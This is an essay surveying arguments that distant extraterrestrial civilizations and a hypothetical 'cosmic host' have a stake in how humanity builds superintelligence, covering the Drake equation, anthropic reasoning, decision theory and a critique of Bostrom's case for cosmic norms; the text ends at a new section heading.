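# Extraterrestrial civilizations and cosmic norms as stakeholders in the AI transition

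## How a civilization elsewhere could be a stakeholder in AI on Earth

In most writing about the future of artificial intelligence, the parties with something to gain or lose are humans, and sometimes animals or the AI systems themselves. In a small body of work, researchers ask whether civilizations on other planets are also stakeholders in the AI transition, meaning parties whose interests or norms should count when someone judges whether the transition succeeded. Many of these civilizations, if they exist, may be too far away for any signal to ever pass between them and Earth. Nobody has ever observed an extraterrestrial civilization, so this work relies on argument and modelling, and its numbers are tentative.

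The AI transition here is the transition to superintelligence, meaning an AI, or a civilization using AI, that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) expected such a system to bring explosive progress in every scientific and technological field. He thought it could also easily surpass humans in moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, so even a perfectly aligned AI could harm somebody its makers never considered.

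### From one planet to billions of galaxies

An AI on Earth could reach a civilization in another galaxy by sending self-copying probes, machines that land on an asteroid or planet, build more machines from the local material and send some of them onward. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what launching such probes from the Solar System would take. In their scheme, robots dismantle Mercury to build a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. Each batch of mirrors powers the mining for the next, so the swarm grows exponentially and is finished in about 31 years. It then powers launchers that fire probes directly at every galaxy within range. With a 30-gram payload, even their most energy-intensive design needs only about six hours of the Sun's output. They estimate that the probes would reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and 4.1 billion at 99 per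 cent of it.

Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg argue for that mass partly by comparison with acorns and bacteria. Their cautious alternative, a 500-ton payload based on a 1980 design, extends the six hours to 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic timescale. They consider AI and self-copying machines plausible within a few thousand years, and a superintelligence might well develop such machines much sooner. If it did, and if its goals led it to expand, those goals could determine how a very large region of space is used.

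The reachable universe is the region that probes launched from Earth could ever get to. It has an edge because the expansion of space is accelerating, so even light sent today will never reach places beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that edge 16.5 billion light years away. Roughly 20 billion galaxies lie within it, fewer than 5 per cent of those in the currently observable universe. Craft travelling at a steady tenth of light speed could reach only a tenth as far, and so a thousandth of the volume. Armstrong and Sandberg's counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies and assume that probes coast, losing speed as space expands.

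About three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable. Ord points out that this is only about one part in five billion of the reachable total, so it is a weak reason to hurry. A year's delay makes up for this loss if it improves the odds of success, or the quality of what a civilization does in each galaxy, by the same fraction.

These distances come from the standard cosmological model, which assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. That assumption looks less secure than it did when Ord wrote. The DESI Collaboration, which has mapped more than 20 million galaxies, combined its results with other data and found evidence that dark energy varies, as *ΛCDM* (2025) recounts. The evidence is at the three- to four-sigma level, below the five sigma physicists usually want before they claim a discovery. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025),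 in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, see compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying, and one model they examined gives a 93.8 per cent preference for a future that may end in the collapse of the universe. If the acceleration instead faded away, Ord's fixed outer limit of 16.5 billion light years would vanish.

### Four roles for distant civilizations

Distant civilizations play four roles in arguments about AI on Earth, and it helps to distinguish these roles because they depend on different assumptions.

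A civilization elsewhere may be a stakeholder because our expansion could harm it. If machines from Earth take a galaxy, others cannot use it, and a species that would have evolved there may never appear. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist Olson (2016) modelled civilizations that expand as fast as they can. He found that if a young civilization sees another already spreading, almost any plausible sighting implies some limit on the young civilization's future growth.

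Other civilizations may also have set norms that we ought to respect. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that a "cosmic host" of powerful beings may have preferences or agreements that bear on how humanity should build AI. Humanity would then be like a new tenant in an old apartment building with quiet hours. She had no vote on them, but she has reasons of both decency and self-interest to keep them.

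A civilization elsewhere could also be a partner in cooperation without contact. A walker might leave split firewood in a mountain hut for people she will never meet, because she expects that walkers who reason as she does are stocking the huts where she will sleep. Civilizations cooperating in this way would have no chance of meeting or of learning what the others did.

Finally, other civilizations may be substitutes for humanity, who would use whatever space it leaves. In this role, they matter for what they would do with that space, not for their own welfare. The value of humanity using the space depends on how much of the resulting good would not happen otherwise. If another civilization would use the space instead, humanity may add very little.

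If a neighbour would make excellent use of a galaxy, humanity does more harm by taking it and loses less by leaving it alone. Harm and substitution both require that the other civilization could use some of the same galaxies as humanity, but cooperation without contact does not. By Ord's figures, a civilization that exists today must lie within 33 billion light years of us for the two spheres of influence ever to overlap.

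### What astronomers have seen

A UCLA team has so far found no radio signals from other civilizations. It spent ten years using the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia to look for narrowband signals, which transmitters produce but nature rarely does. The search covered more than 70,000 stars and flagged 100 million candidate signals, all of which turned out to be human in origin, according to Universe Today's *We've Been Listening for Ten Years. Here's What We Heard*. The team concludes, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 16,000 stars within 20,000 light years has a transmitter strong enough for the search to detect.

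More recent searches have also found nothing. *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* (Mogensen, 2026) covers one of them. *Are There Aliens on the Famous Exoplanet K2-18b?* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes another, which used telescopes in New Mexico and South Africa to observe a planet 124 light years away. That team discarded faint signals and the frequency bands most crowded with human transmissions, so it could have missed a transmitter that was weak or broadcasting in those bands.

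This record is consistent with our being alone, but also with civilizations being common and far away. If one galaxy in a million had a civilization, the reachable universe would contain about 20,000 civilizations, and the Milky Way would most likely still be silent apart from us.

A civilization that had spread across many galaxies might not be visible from Earth. In Ord's example, a civilization expands towards Earth at half the speed of light and has already come half the way when its first light gets here. If it travelled at close to the speed of light, it would arrive almost as soon as we could see it. It could also delay any conspicuous engineering in each galaxy until the light would reach others too late to warn them.

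The silence does count against a universe full of old civilizations that all spread as fast as they can. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from more than two and a half million galaxies. There is no sign that any did. Robin Hanson treats this kind of absence as data in his model of grabby civilizations, which expand at a common high speed until they meet one another.

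### The Drake equation and the chance that we are alone

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where everybody was, and the mismatch between the number of stars and the lack of visitors has carried the name "Fermi paradox" since. The usual way to get a large expected number of civilizations is the Drake equation:

$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

*N* is the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. It is the product of the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per star with planets, the fraction of those habitable planets where life starts, the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable.

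Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. Their toy example multiplies nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance of a civilization at any given star. If all nine are set to the midpoint, 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, many times over, the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of the draws, because several factors are sometimes low together, which the best-guess method ignores.

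The most uncertain term in the Drake equation is how easily life starts. Sandberg and colleagues think that current science leaves the rate uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They centre their distribution on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is a generous choice, and spread it very widely on both sides. The resulting mean number of civilizations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. They get a 52 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way and a 38 per cent chance that it is alone in the observable universe.

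They then take account of the silence, and the result depends on what one thinks it shows. Failing to find signals from a thousand nearby stars barely changes the figures, to 53 and 39 per cent. If one assumes that civilizations would settle the galaxy permanently once they could, the absence of any settlement in this part of it raises the figures to 99.6 and 85 per cent.

The reliability of this result depends mostly on the width of that one distribution, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The very low rates rest partly on an analogy with proteins, which would take far longer than the age of the universe to fold by blind search. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has shaped them to. If early chemistry had a comparable shortcut, the bottom of the range would rise a great deal, though Sandberg and colleagues regard such a shortcut as speculative. They also tried a method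 that relies less on their own views, combining values that other scientists had published for each factor. It gave a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and only a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Being alone in the observable universe is therefore a serious possibility, but its probability could be 10 per cent or several times that, even before accounting for any observations of the sky.

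An empty observable universe would affect the four roles unevenly. There would be hardly anyone for humanity to displace, or to take over if humanity fails. Partners without contact could still exist, because the cosmos almost certainly extends far beyond what we can observe. Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite* treats an infinite universe as the reasonable default. If that is right and the same physics holds everywhere, other civilizations should exist somewhere, even if the chance of intelligence arising on any given planet is tiny.

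### Reasoning from one's own existence

Besides the chemistry and the radio surveys, some philosophers would count the reasoner's own existence as evidence. The two main rules for using this evidence can give very different answers.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that one should reason as if one were selected at random from all the observers in some chosen group, the "reference class".

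Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely. In the first, the universe contains one young civilization like ours. In the second, it contains nine young civilizations and 81 old ones. All civilizations have the same population. SIA gives the second hypothesis a probability of 90 per cent, because it has nine times as many young civilizations. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, a random observer is certain to be in a young civilization if the first hypothesis is true, but has only a one in ten chance if the second is. The first hypothesis therefore gets about 91 per cent. If the reference class includes only young civilizations, SSA leaves the two hypotheses equally likely.

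Critics of the self-indication assumption (SIA) complain that it favors theories merely for containing more people, while critics of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) reply that nobody has a principled way to choose the reference class it needs. Anyone who accepts SIA should put the chance that we are alone lower than Sandberg and colleagues do.

### Choosing when someone else is choosing the same way

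Cooperation without contact depends on what makes a choice rational, which is disputed. In causal decision theory (CDT), the rationality of an act depends on what it causes, while in evidential decision theory (EDT) it depends on what the act is evidence for, which can include what similar agents do elsewhere.

The standard test is a prisoner's dilemma between two near-identical agents, such as two copies of one program running in separate rooms. Each agent can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose that whichever option one agent picks, there is a 90 per cent chance that the other picks the same.

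An agent that follows EDT treats its own cooperation as good evidence that its twin will cooperate. It expects an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that follows CDT reasons that its choice can't affect what its twin does. Defecting earns it 5 points instead of 3 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects, so it defects. Two CDT agents therefore get 1 point each, while two EDT agents would get 3 each.

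The calculation is the same if the rooms are in different galaxies, but the 90 per cent figure is much harder to defend. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperation only when the chance of a matching choice is above five in seven, or about 71 per cent, and nobody has observed a mind from another planet to compare with our own.

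## Bostrom's argument that cosmic norms exist and bind us

Bostrom thinks that beings far more powerful than humanity probably exist, that they may have rules among themselves, and that those rules may apply to us. He calls these beings the cosmic host, which he defines as the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. By "cosmos" he means everything that exists, including any other universes and anything outside physics. Members of the host would presumably have superintelligent AI, self-copying probes and the means to simulate whole histories like ours. Any that live under other physical laws may have powers that are impossible in our universe.

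His 2024 draft is an outline in bullet points, and some of its steps take a single line. Its first six sections amount to an argument with six premises:

1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. There may be regions that the host does not directly control.
3. The host may care about what happens in those regions.
4. It may be able to influence them indirectly.
5. Its members may share cosmic norms, meaning rules or cooperative expectations that hold among them.
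6. If cosmic norms exist, we have reasons of self-interest and of morality to respect them.

Four of these premises are claims about what may be true, so the argument can show at most that we may have reason to respect norms that may exist. Bostrom states his conclusion in roughly those terms and assigns no probability to any step.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critical essay from March 2026, reconstructs the argument as a series of assumptions, each of which depends on the earlier ones. First, advanced minds must be rational in some useful sense, which Bostrom assumes without argument. At least some of them must be able to coordinate on a large scale, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must then bind us, or make it prudent for us to comply. Finally, a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences.

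### Five ways for a host to exist

Bostrom lists several ways for the first premise to be true, and any one of them would be enough.

We might live in a computer simulation. An advanced civilization could run huge numbers of simulated histories with conscious people in them. If that happens often, most people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we should take seriously the possibility that we are too. If we are, at least one simulator exists.

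The universe might also be infinite. If space is flat or open, much the same everywhere, and does not loop back on itself, then the universe is infinite and would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations. A finite universe would also suffice if it were large enough. This argument does not require other civilizations in the observable universe, whose existence Bostrom considers very far from certain and "arguably not even likely". The failed radio searches and the calculations by Sandberg and colleagues therefore barely weaken his first premise.

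Some physical theories include universes besides our own. Some versions of cosmic inflation, the idea that space expanded extremely fast at the start, predict a vast or infinite number of them. String theory seems to allow a vast number of vacuum states, each of which might be a universe.

Bostrom is more hesitant about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. The branches that contain other civilizations might have so little weight that they hardly matter to our decisions. But he also describes a case in which many-worlds matters a great deal. Suppose that a fair quantum coin settles whether a simulator arises, and that a simulator, if there is one, creates vast numbers of people like us. If only one outcome happens, the chance that we are simulated is about a half (leaving aside the self-indication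 assumption). If both outcomes happen, in separate branches, simulated people far outnumber the others even after each branch counts for only half, so we should think it very likely that we are simulated. How likely we are to be simulated in this case therefore depends on whether many-worlds is true, which is unsettled.

The fourth route is supernatural. A powerful deity, or several, would fit the definition of a host, and some religions hold that one exists.

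The last route is that humans may build superintelligences that themselves become a host. Bostrom points out that only this route depends on what we do. It is also an odd source of outside authority, because people would be deferring to norms they had helped create.

The self-indication assumption is not a sixth route, but anyone who accepts it should think a large, populated cosmos more likely.

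The first premise looks fairly safe, mainly because the universe very probably extends far beyond what we can observe. But the kind of host this best supports is the least useful to the argument. If advanced civilizations are scattered through an infinite space and can never meet, none of them dominates anything beyond its own region. "The host" is then only a collective name for these civilizations, and their existence is no evidence that they agree on anything. Simulators and gods would have real power over us, but the case for them is much weaker.

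### Influence without control

Even a very powerful host might not control what happens on Earth. If life is sparse, perhaps no member of the host can reach us. A simulator could change anything, but the purpose of the simulation might require leaving us alone. In some theologies, God holds back so that humans can choose freely. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it, but they refuse because that would be disrespectful, though they go on hoping.

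The host might care about such places out of benevolence, but also for strategic reasons. For example, one member, B, might predict how humans will act and adjust its own behaviour to the prediction. If B's behaviour affects something that another member, A, values, then A has a stake in human choices even if it has no interest in humans themselves.

Indirect influence can be ordinary causal influence that is delayed. A civilization that is out of reach today may later meet a stronger one, or may build a superintelligence that joins the host. A simulator may no longer have a reason to hold back. Similarly, in some theologies God leaves people free during their lives and shapes the fate of their souls more directly after they die.

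The stranger form requires no contact. Suppose humans care about animal suffering wherever it occurs. Suppose also that a civilization in a galaxy we will never see runs enormous nature reserves, and decides how kindly to run them by predicting how species like ours treat weaker creatures. Human conduct would then be linked to the suffering of animals in those reserves, even though the two civilizations never exchange a signal.

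For this to work, the distant civilization must predict us well without having observed us and act on its prediction, and we must have some idea of what it wants. Even then, evidential decision theory can give us a reason to oblige, but causal decision theory cannot, because the other side has already made its prediction. Bostrom's fourth premise therefore divides into an uncontroversial claim about future contact and a controversial claim about rational choice, and only the second applies to a host that can never reach us.

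Conditional influence can also be hostile. The same civilization could decide to make its reserves crueller unless species like ours obeyed it. Premises 1 to 4 would then all be true, but most people would call this extortion.

### Norms, and rules that the strong impose

Bostrom expects cosmic norms to resemble human ones. Clubs and cultures have norms, and the Geneva Conventions apply to most of the world. At the cosmic level, there might be cooperative frameworks, or patterns of behaviour that are stable because everybody expects them to continue. He allows that the cosmic host could be anything from a group whose members are in open conflict to a single unified being.

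*What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes norms from domination, which Bostrom does not. It defines a norm as a standard that several agents understand and expect one another to keep, and that they uphold by enforcing it on each other or through mutual restraint. It calls a rule domination if the rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort. A simulator that deletes every world it dislikes has no norms in this sense, even if its dislikes are predictable. Bostrom defines the host as whoever's preferences dominate, so his definition covers both norms and domination. The distinction matters for the sixth premise because people under domination have strong prudential reasons to comply but lack the moral reasons that come from taking part in a fair arrangement.

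Bostrom first suggests that norms in the proper sense might arise because members of the host developed under similar pressures and so came to want the same things. Some philosophers hold that sufficiently enlightened people converge on one set of values. Societies with AI advisers and reliable ways of redesigning themselves might also drift towards the same values from different starting points. Human societies have not converged very far, but Bostrom doesn't count this as strong evidence against the idea, because the technology that might cause convergence does not exist yet. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it gives no positive reason to expect convergence.

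Members of the host might also agree because civilizations that failed to align their AIs all produced AIs misaligned in the same direction. Nobody understands the mechanisms well enough to rule this out. Such a host could be very united, and its norms might have nothing to do with what any biological species ever valued.

Where members physically meet, norms could develop from their dealings, as they do between people, but distance makes this much harder than on Earth. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and a reply takes as long to return. The essay points out that delays on this scale turn most dealings into one-off encounters, in which reputation and retaliation have little effect. Nor could a civilization easily check what happens deep inside another's territory, so norms that arise from contact might cover only behaviour at the borders. The essay also describes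 a middle case, in which strong civilizations influence regions they don't govern because this takes fewer resources than conquest. They would have to settle their policies in advance, since they could not keep renegotiating them.

Members that never meet could still coordinate by modelling one another, each choosing based on what it expects the rest to choose. This is the most speculative route, because it works only if the minds are similar enough to predict each other. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022) mentions a related motive, which is that a civilization may mind the disapproval of others, who can disapprove of a type of act without ever learning who committed it.

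Bostrom's argument allows for conflict within the host. Quarrelling members might still favour a common norm, just as two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator powerful enough to end the fighting. But countries at war often have that wish and usually get no arbitrator, so favouring a common norm may not be enough to bring one about.

### Civilizations that would not join

Some advanced civilizations may have no interest in what happens elsewhere. *What can we say about the cosmic host* collects proposals for how this could happen from astrobiology and science fiction. The novelist Stanisław Lem imagined civilizations that stop expanding because they have grown too complex, and merge into their surroundings. Others might hide because they expect any contact to end in war. On the "aestivation" hypothesis, civilizations shut down most of their activity for billions of years, until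 the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. The futurist John Smart suggests that they turn inward, towards ever smaller and denser forms of computation, and that they would refuse to send messages because a message would make its recipients more like the sender and so reduce the variety of minds. Milan Ćirković raises the possibility that intelligence fades once a species has adapted so well that nothing surprises it.

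The usual answer, which Armstrong and Sandberg have given, is that a peaceful civilization will still expand if a single faction wants to and launching probes takes few resources. This is a good reason to expect some civilizations to spread, but it does little to show that they would agree on rules. If anything, the members with the strongest appetite for territory would end up dominating.

Bostrom could reply that civilizations that stay at home do not dominate at the largest scale, so they were never part of the cosmic host. That is correct by his definition, but it weakens the case that the norms bind us. If most advanced civilizations are dormant, hide or turn inward, cosmic norms are the rules of an ambitious minority. Offending that minority may still be dangerous, but we could not assume that its norms reflect what wise civilizations in general believe.

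The essay also raises doubts about whether alien minds would reason as we do. Many animals cope well with simple rules of thumb that suit their surroundings, and elaborate reasoning sometimes works less well. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that human-style intelligence is a recent accident and that evolution does not tend towards it. He thinks dolphins and octopuses have not built radio telescopes partly because they have no use for them.

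These doubts matter more for aliens in general than for members of the host. Any agent that launches self-copying probes or runs simulated worlds must be able to plan over long periods and correct mistakes, whatever its ancestors were like. But an agent can plan well without having moral concepts. Philosophers disagree about whether a fully rational agent would recognise moral reasons. If it need not, a host could be extremely competent and still have no norms that a human would recognise as moral.

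### Prudence, and morality as a structure of norms

The prudential reason to comply with cosmic norms is that our interests may suffer if we violate them, or benefit if we keep them. Bostrom illustrates this with a company in which a worker reports to a junior manager, who reports to a senior manager. Although the senior manager never deals with the worker directly, the worker should pay attention to what the senior manager wants, because it affects how the junior manager will react.

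No government or employer on Earth takes instructions from a cosmic host, so the middle link is missing here. Bostrom answers that people accused of breaking a local rule can sometimes defend themselves by showing that it conflicts with a higher one, so higher norms can matter even where nobody is keeping track of them. He concedes that this defence will probably fail if it requires a long chain of reasoning, and an appeal to the norms of unseen superintelligences would need a very long one. The prudential reason to follow cosmic norms is therefore strongest if we live in a simulation, if there is a god who judges us, or if we expect to meet someone powerful later.

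Bostrom offers three moral grounds for respecting cosmic norms, as alternatives, so the argument needs only one of them.

On the constitutive ground, cosmic norms are part of what morality is. This idea depends on the theory of morality in the 2022 paper, where Bostrom treats morality, law and custom as broadly the same sort of arrangement for regulating conduct. A society's moral norms are the rules that describe how its members would praise and blame one another if someone corrected their more obvious mistakes. Suppose villagers condemn a baker for poisoning a well, but she was never near it. Their anger depends on a factual error, so all we can infer from it about the village's norms is that they forbid poisoning. Bostrom allows only a small amount of correction, because an accused person can point out a plain error but cannot make her accusers reflect for a million years. If the facts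 about these corrected patterns of praise and blame are definite enough, then moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, is true on some definitions.

Smaller communities have their own norms within larger ones, as a profession does within a society and a society does within humanity. The norms of the cosmic host would be at the top of this hierarchy, and Bostrom connects them with a "higher morality". Someone who disagrees with her whole society, and would still disagree after it had corrected its errors, might be right by this higher standard. The host's members might also already hold the views they would reach after long reflection, because they have had the time and intelligence to reflect.

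Bostrom accepts that powerful actors have more say in forming norms, and he raises the worry that this makes morality a matter of power. He answers that norms protecting the weak do arise among humans, sometimes because one elite faction needs popular support against another and sometimes because people are altruistic. He adds that powerful actors who care about the weak can push for such norms or help with their own resources. These answers establish that a host could protect the weak, but how likely it is to do so remains unknown, particularly if it grew out of failed attempts at alignment.

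He has another answer, from the philosophy of language. Even if our ancestors had adopted the norm "might makes right", it would perhaps still have been impermissible to mistreat the powerless, because "permissible" in our language may refer to a fixed standard. People in that history would then mean something else by the word, and their saying "might makes right" would not make it true in our sense.

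This defence of the weak creates a problem for the constitutive ground. If "right" in our language refers to a fixed standard of our own, then whatever the host calls "right" may be something else, which we are free to ignore. Bostrom comes close to this conclusion when he discusses two communities, one holding that everybody should favour only blue people and the other that everybody should favour only green people. If the two are fairly separate, each can treat the other's "ought" as a foreign concept of little concern. He recommends a shared vocabulary for communities that are similar and interact a good deal. A host that can never reach us is about as separate as a community can be, so by his own account the constitutive ground looks weakest for the civilizations whose existence is most probable.

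### Good manners and expert opinion

The derivative ground does not make cosmic norms part of morality. It starts from the ordinary moral reasons that people have to defer, comply and cooperate. Bostrom gives three examples:

- A traveller shares a sleeping compartment with several people who have all asked to keep the window open. She is strong enough to shut it against their wishes, and she may still have moral reason to leave it open.
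- A guest may have moral reason to follow the rules of the house, even if they seem odd or misguided.
- A new immigrant may have moral reason to obey laws that she thinks mildly harmful, although she had no part in making them and nobody would catch her breaking them.

Bostrom thinks that reasons of this kind can arise in most moral theories, and his examples are persuasive for trains and houses. But in all of them the newcomer knows the rule or can ask, and she has entered a place where others already were. Humanity evolved where it is, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody else is here. The comparison fits much better if we are simulated, since we would be living on somebody else's hardware, or if our descendants travel into space that others have settled.

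The sacrifices in the examples are also small. An open window means a cold night, and Bostrom specifies that the immigrant's laws are *mildly* harmful. Few people think that good manners require obeying monstrous laws. If a cosmic norm required a great sacrifice from humanity, the derivative ground alone would probably not justify it.

The epistemic ground is for people who think that moral truth does not depend on what anyone wants or agrees to. On this view, the host is a body of experts. Humans are one species with a peculiar evolutionary past and a troubled history, and there is no obvious reason why we should be better at finding moral truths than the typical member of the host, who far surpasses us in nearly every other field of knowledge.

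The argument for deferring to the host's expertise assumes that its members have applied their abilities to ethics, but the definition of a host selects them for power. More importantly, expertise would be a reason to defer to the host's beliefs about morality, but cosmic norms are what its members expect of one another, and the two could differ a great deal. Similarly, a tobacco company may employ excellent doctors whose private views on smoking are worth knowing, but that is no reason to adopt the company's policy on it.

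The constitutive and epistemic grounds for deferring to cosmic norms can't both hold, because the first assumes that morality consists in those norms and the second assumes that it is independent of them. A person who is unsure about the nature of morality still has some reason to defer in either case. Anyone who thinks that morality comes from what humans would care about on reflection can reject both grounds, which leaves good manners as the only reason to defer.

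### Whether simulators, aliens and gods could share one set of norms

Each kind of host would stand in a different relation to us and to the others.

| Kind of host | How it could affect us | What might lead it to share norms with others |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators | Directly, unless something holds them back | Suspicion that they live in a simulation too |
| Distant civilizations in our universe | By arriving later, or by acting on predictions about us | Similar development, contact, or modelling one another |
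| Civilizations in other universes | Only by acting on predictions about us | The same as above without contact, and perhaps under different physics |
| Deities | Directly, on many religious accounts | Nothing, if there is one supreme being |
| Superintelligences that humans build | Directly, once they exist | The goals and habits their builders give them |

Simulation is the best candidate for a link between these beings. Bostrom notes that if simulations are possible, civilizations may be uncertain about where they are in the cosmos and how they relate to others. A simulator that suspects it is itself simulated might treat the beings it simulates as it hopes its own simulator will treat it. An alien civilization might reason in the same way. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a being that knows nothing is above it, as a supreme god would, or to a simulator confident that nobody is simulating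 it.

Having several possible kinds of host also supports the first premise much more than the later ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that simulators, aliens and gods each have an independent 30 per cent chance of existing. The chance that at least one kind exists is then 66 per cent. If each kind that exists has only a 20 per cent chance of having norms that we ought to respect, the chance that any such norms exist is about 17 per cent. That 17 per cent doesn't apply to any single rule, because the simulators might want us to be entertaining, the aliens might want us to stay in the Solar System, and the gods might want worship. If only one kind of host supports a rule, the chance that the rule is a norm we ought to respect is 6 per cent.

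A religious reader may see less of a gap between the candidates. Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, argues that the host is God in function. He considers it a natural being and finds close parallels in Mormon scripture, including a God who gives up power over the world so that people can learn to become like him. Cannon also argues that superintelligences of roughly equal power will tend to cooperate, and that such cooperation becomes practically indistinguishable from compassion. If so, the content of the norms would be much less mysterious. But cooperation among equals is a poor guide to how superintelligences would treat humans, who are far less powerful.

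### Acting on norms that nobody has seen

Nobody knows what the cosmic norms are, or whether there are any, but Bostrom offers some guesses about what they require. He suggests that we should avoid harming or disrespecting things on Earth that the host is likely to care about, cooperate where everyone gains, and help to uphold the cosmic order. He also suggests that we should secure resources and later place them under the control of cosmic norms, as a contribution to a common pool. He thinks we should be modest, peaceful and willing to learn, and not insist too much on getting our own way. Even if the norms are abstract, he thinks there may be a short version that anyone can understand, such as "loving kindness".

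Most of this is ordinary decency, which someone who had never heard of a cosmic host could accept. The guess about resources is different, because following it could mean taking control of a large part of the reachable universe on behalf of beings who haven't asked for it. That is hard to reconcile with modesty, and a host that valued restraint might prefer us to leave those galaxies alone. Bostrom doesn't explain how to choose between the guesses about resources and modesty when they conflict, as they do over whether to claim those galaxies.

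The author of *What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes a different list, a minimal set of norms that could suit minds of any origin:

- keep accurate beliefs and avoid self-deception;
- give some moral weight to every being whose welfare matters;
- put the prevention of extreme suffering first;
- cooperate with similar agents elsewhere, in proportion to how closely one's choices are linked to theirs;
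- prefer reversible options and avoid permanent commitments.

The list is meant for minds that are already reflective, cooperative and concerned with the cosmos at large, so it unsurprisingly includes cooperation. A civilization of conquerors would not arrive at it. The author also accepts that the priority on suffering is controversial. A contributor to *Acausal normalcy*, an online discussion of cooperation without contact, defends that priority after reading widely in moral philosophy. The contributor found that every other norm was either very specific or in conflict with some theory, while almost no theory conflicted with reducing suffering, though all of these theories were developed by humans.

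Bostrom's list includes gathering resources, while the essay's list includes avoiding commitments we can't undo. Both are sympathetic attempts to work out the same unknown norms, but they lead to different advice about expansion, and nobody can check either list against the norms themselves.

Bostrom's partial reply is that people in a dispute often see it more clearly when they imagine how a neutral observer would judge it, even if they don't know the observer's opinion in advance. Asking what minds with another evolutionary history would think of our moral views could help in the same way. This is sensible advice against parochialism, but it would work equally well if no cosmic host existed, because it draws only on our own opinions.

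He also suggests keeping resources available, and the willingness to use them for moral ends, until we can hear from the host or have become nearly as wise as it is. But he sees two problems with waiting. Cosmic norms might already apply to what we do now, and our descendants might not be willing to follow the norms once they know what they are. Someone who doesn't know whether she will turn out strong or weak has a selfish reason to support fair rules, but she may lose that reason once she learns she is strong. Humans now know very little about their place in the cosmos. A wiser and better-informed humanity might discover that no one can threaten it, and it would then comply only if it cared about morality for its own sake.

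None of this requires much sacrifice at present. Bostrom argues that cosmic cooperation is worth some investment if it has even a small chance of working, and his example is rescuing a bumblebee that has strayed into the house. He does not want anyone to multiply the value of one bee by the number of bees in the world and give up everything else to save them. It is less clear where the investment should stop. His open questions include how his approach would handle infinities and "Pascal's mugging", the problem of tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominating every decision.

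## What Bostrom's argument asks of people building superintelligence

For people building superintelligence, the general advice to be humble becomes a design goal. Bostrom thinks humanity has moral and prudential reasons to make any superintelligence it creates a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects the norms of the cosmic host as its abilities grow. He compares these to parents' reasons for raising children who will be good citizens. The advice applies both to separate AI systems and to human civilization itself if it becomes superintelligent.

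### The good cosmic citizen

Bostrom expects that cosmic norms might let a newcomer use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes, however selfish or eccentric, just as a good citizen who keeps her town's rules and helps her neighbours still has her own house and hobbies. The newcomer might also have a legitimate say in what the norms should be.

How large a say it has is not for the newcomer to decide. Bostrom lists some voting schemes that a cosmic order might conceivably use:

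- one vote per person, per country or per civilization;
- one vote per joule of free energy, or per basic computing operation;
- extra votes for civilizations that arrived earlier, or that are more powerful;
- extra votes for civilizations with certain kinds of preferences.

The choice of scheme could greatly change a civilization's share of the votes. A young civilization might have ten billion people and the energy of one star, while an old one consists of a single mind running on a thousand stars. The young civilization would have nearly all the votes if each person gets one, half if each civilization gets one, and about a thousandth if votes are proportional to energy. It would probably find the first scheme the fairest, but Bostrom advises it not to insist on that scheme if the cosmic order uses another.

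This is a lot to ask, because some of these schemes look unjust by human standards. If votes are allocated by power alone, for example, the arrangement looks more like domination than a norm.

Bostrom also thinks a good cosmic citizen might help make peace if members of the host are in conflict. By analogy, countries outside a war can provide humanitarian aid, promote the laws of armed conflict and propose settlements that leave both sides better off. He warns that clumsy meddling can do harm and drag the mediator into the fight.

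The host might even judge how we reach our decisions. Bostrom suggests that a "hard maximizing mindset" could be wrong in itself, and that "game theory may be morally suspect". These suggestions fit awkwardly with the rest of his argument, which relies on strategic reasoning to explain how a host could influence places it can't reach.

### Why the host might want superintelligence on Earth

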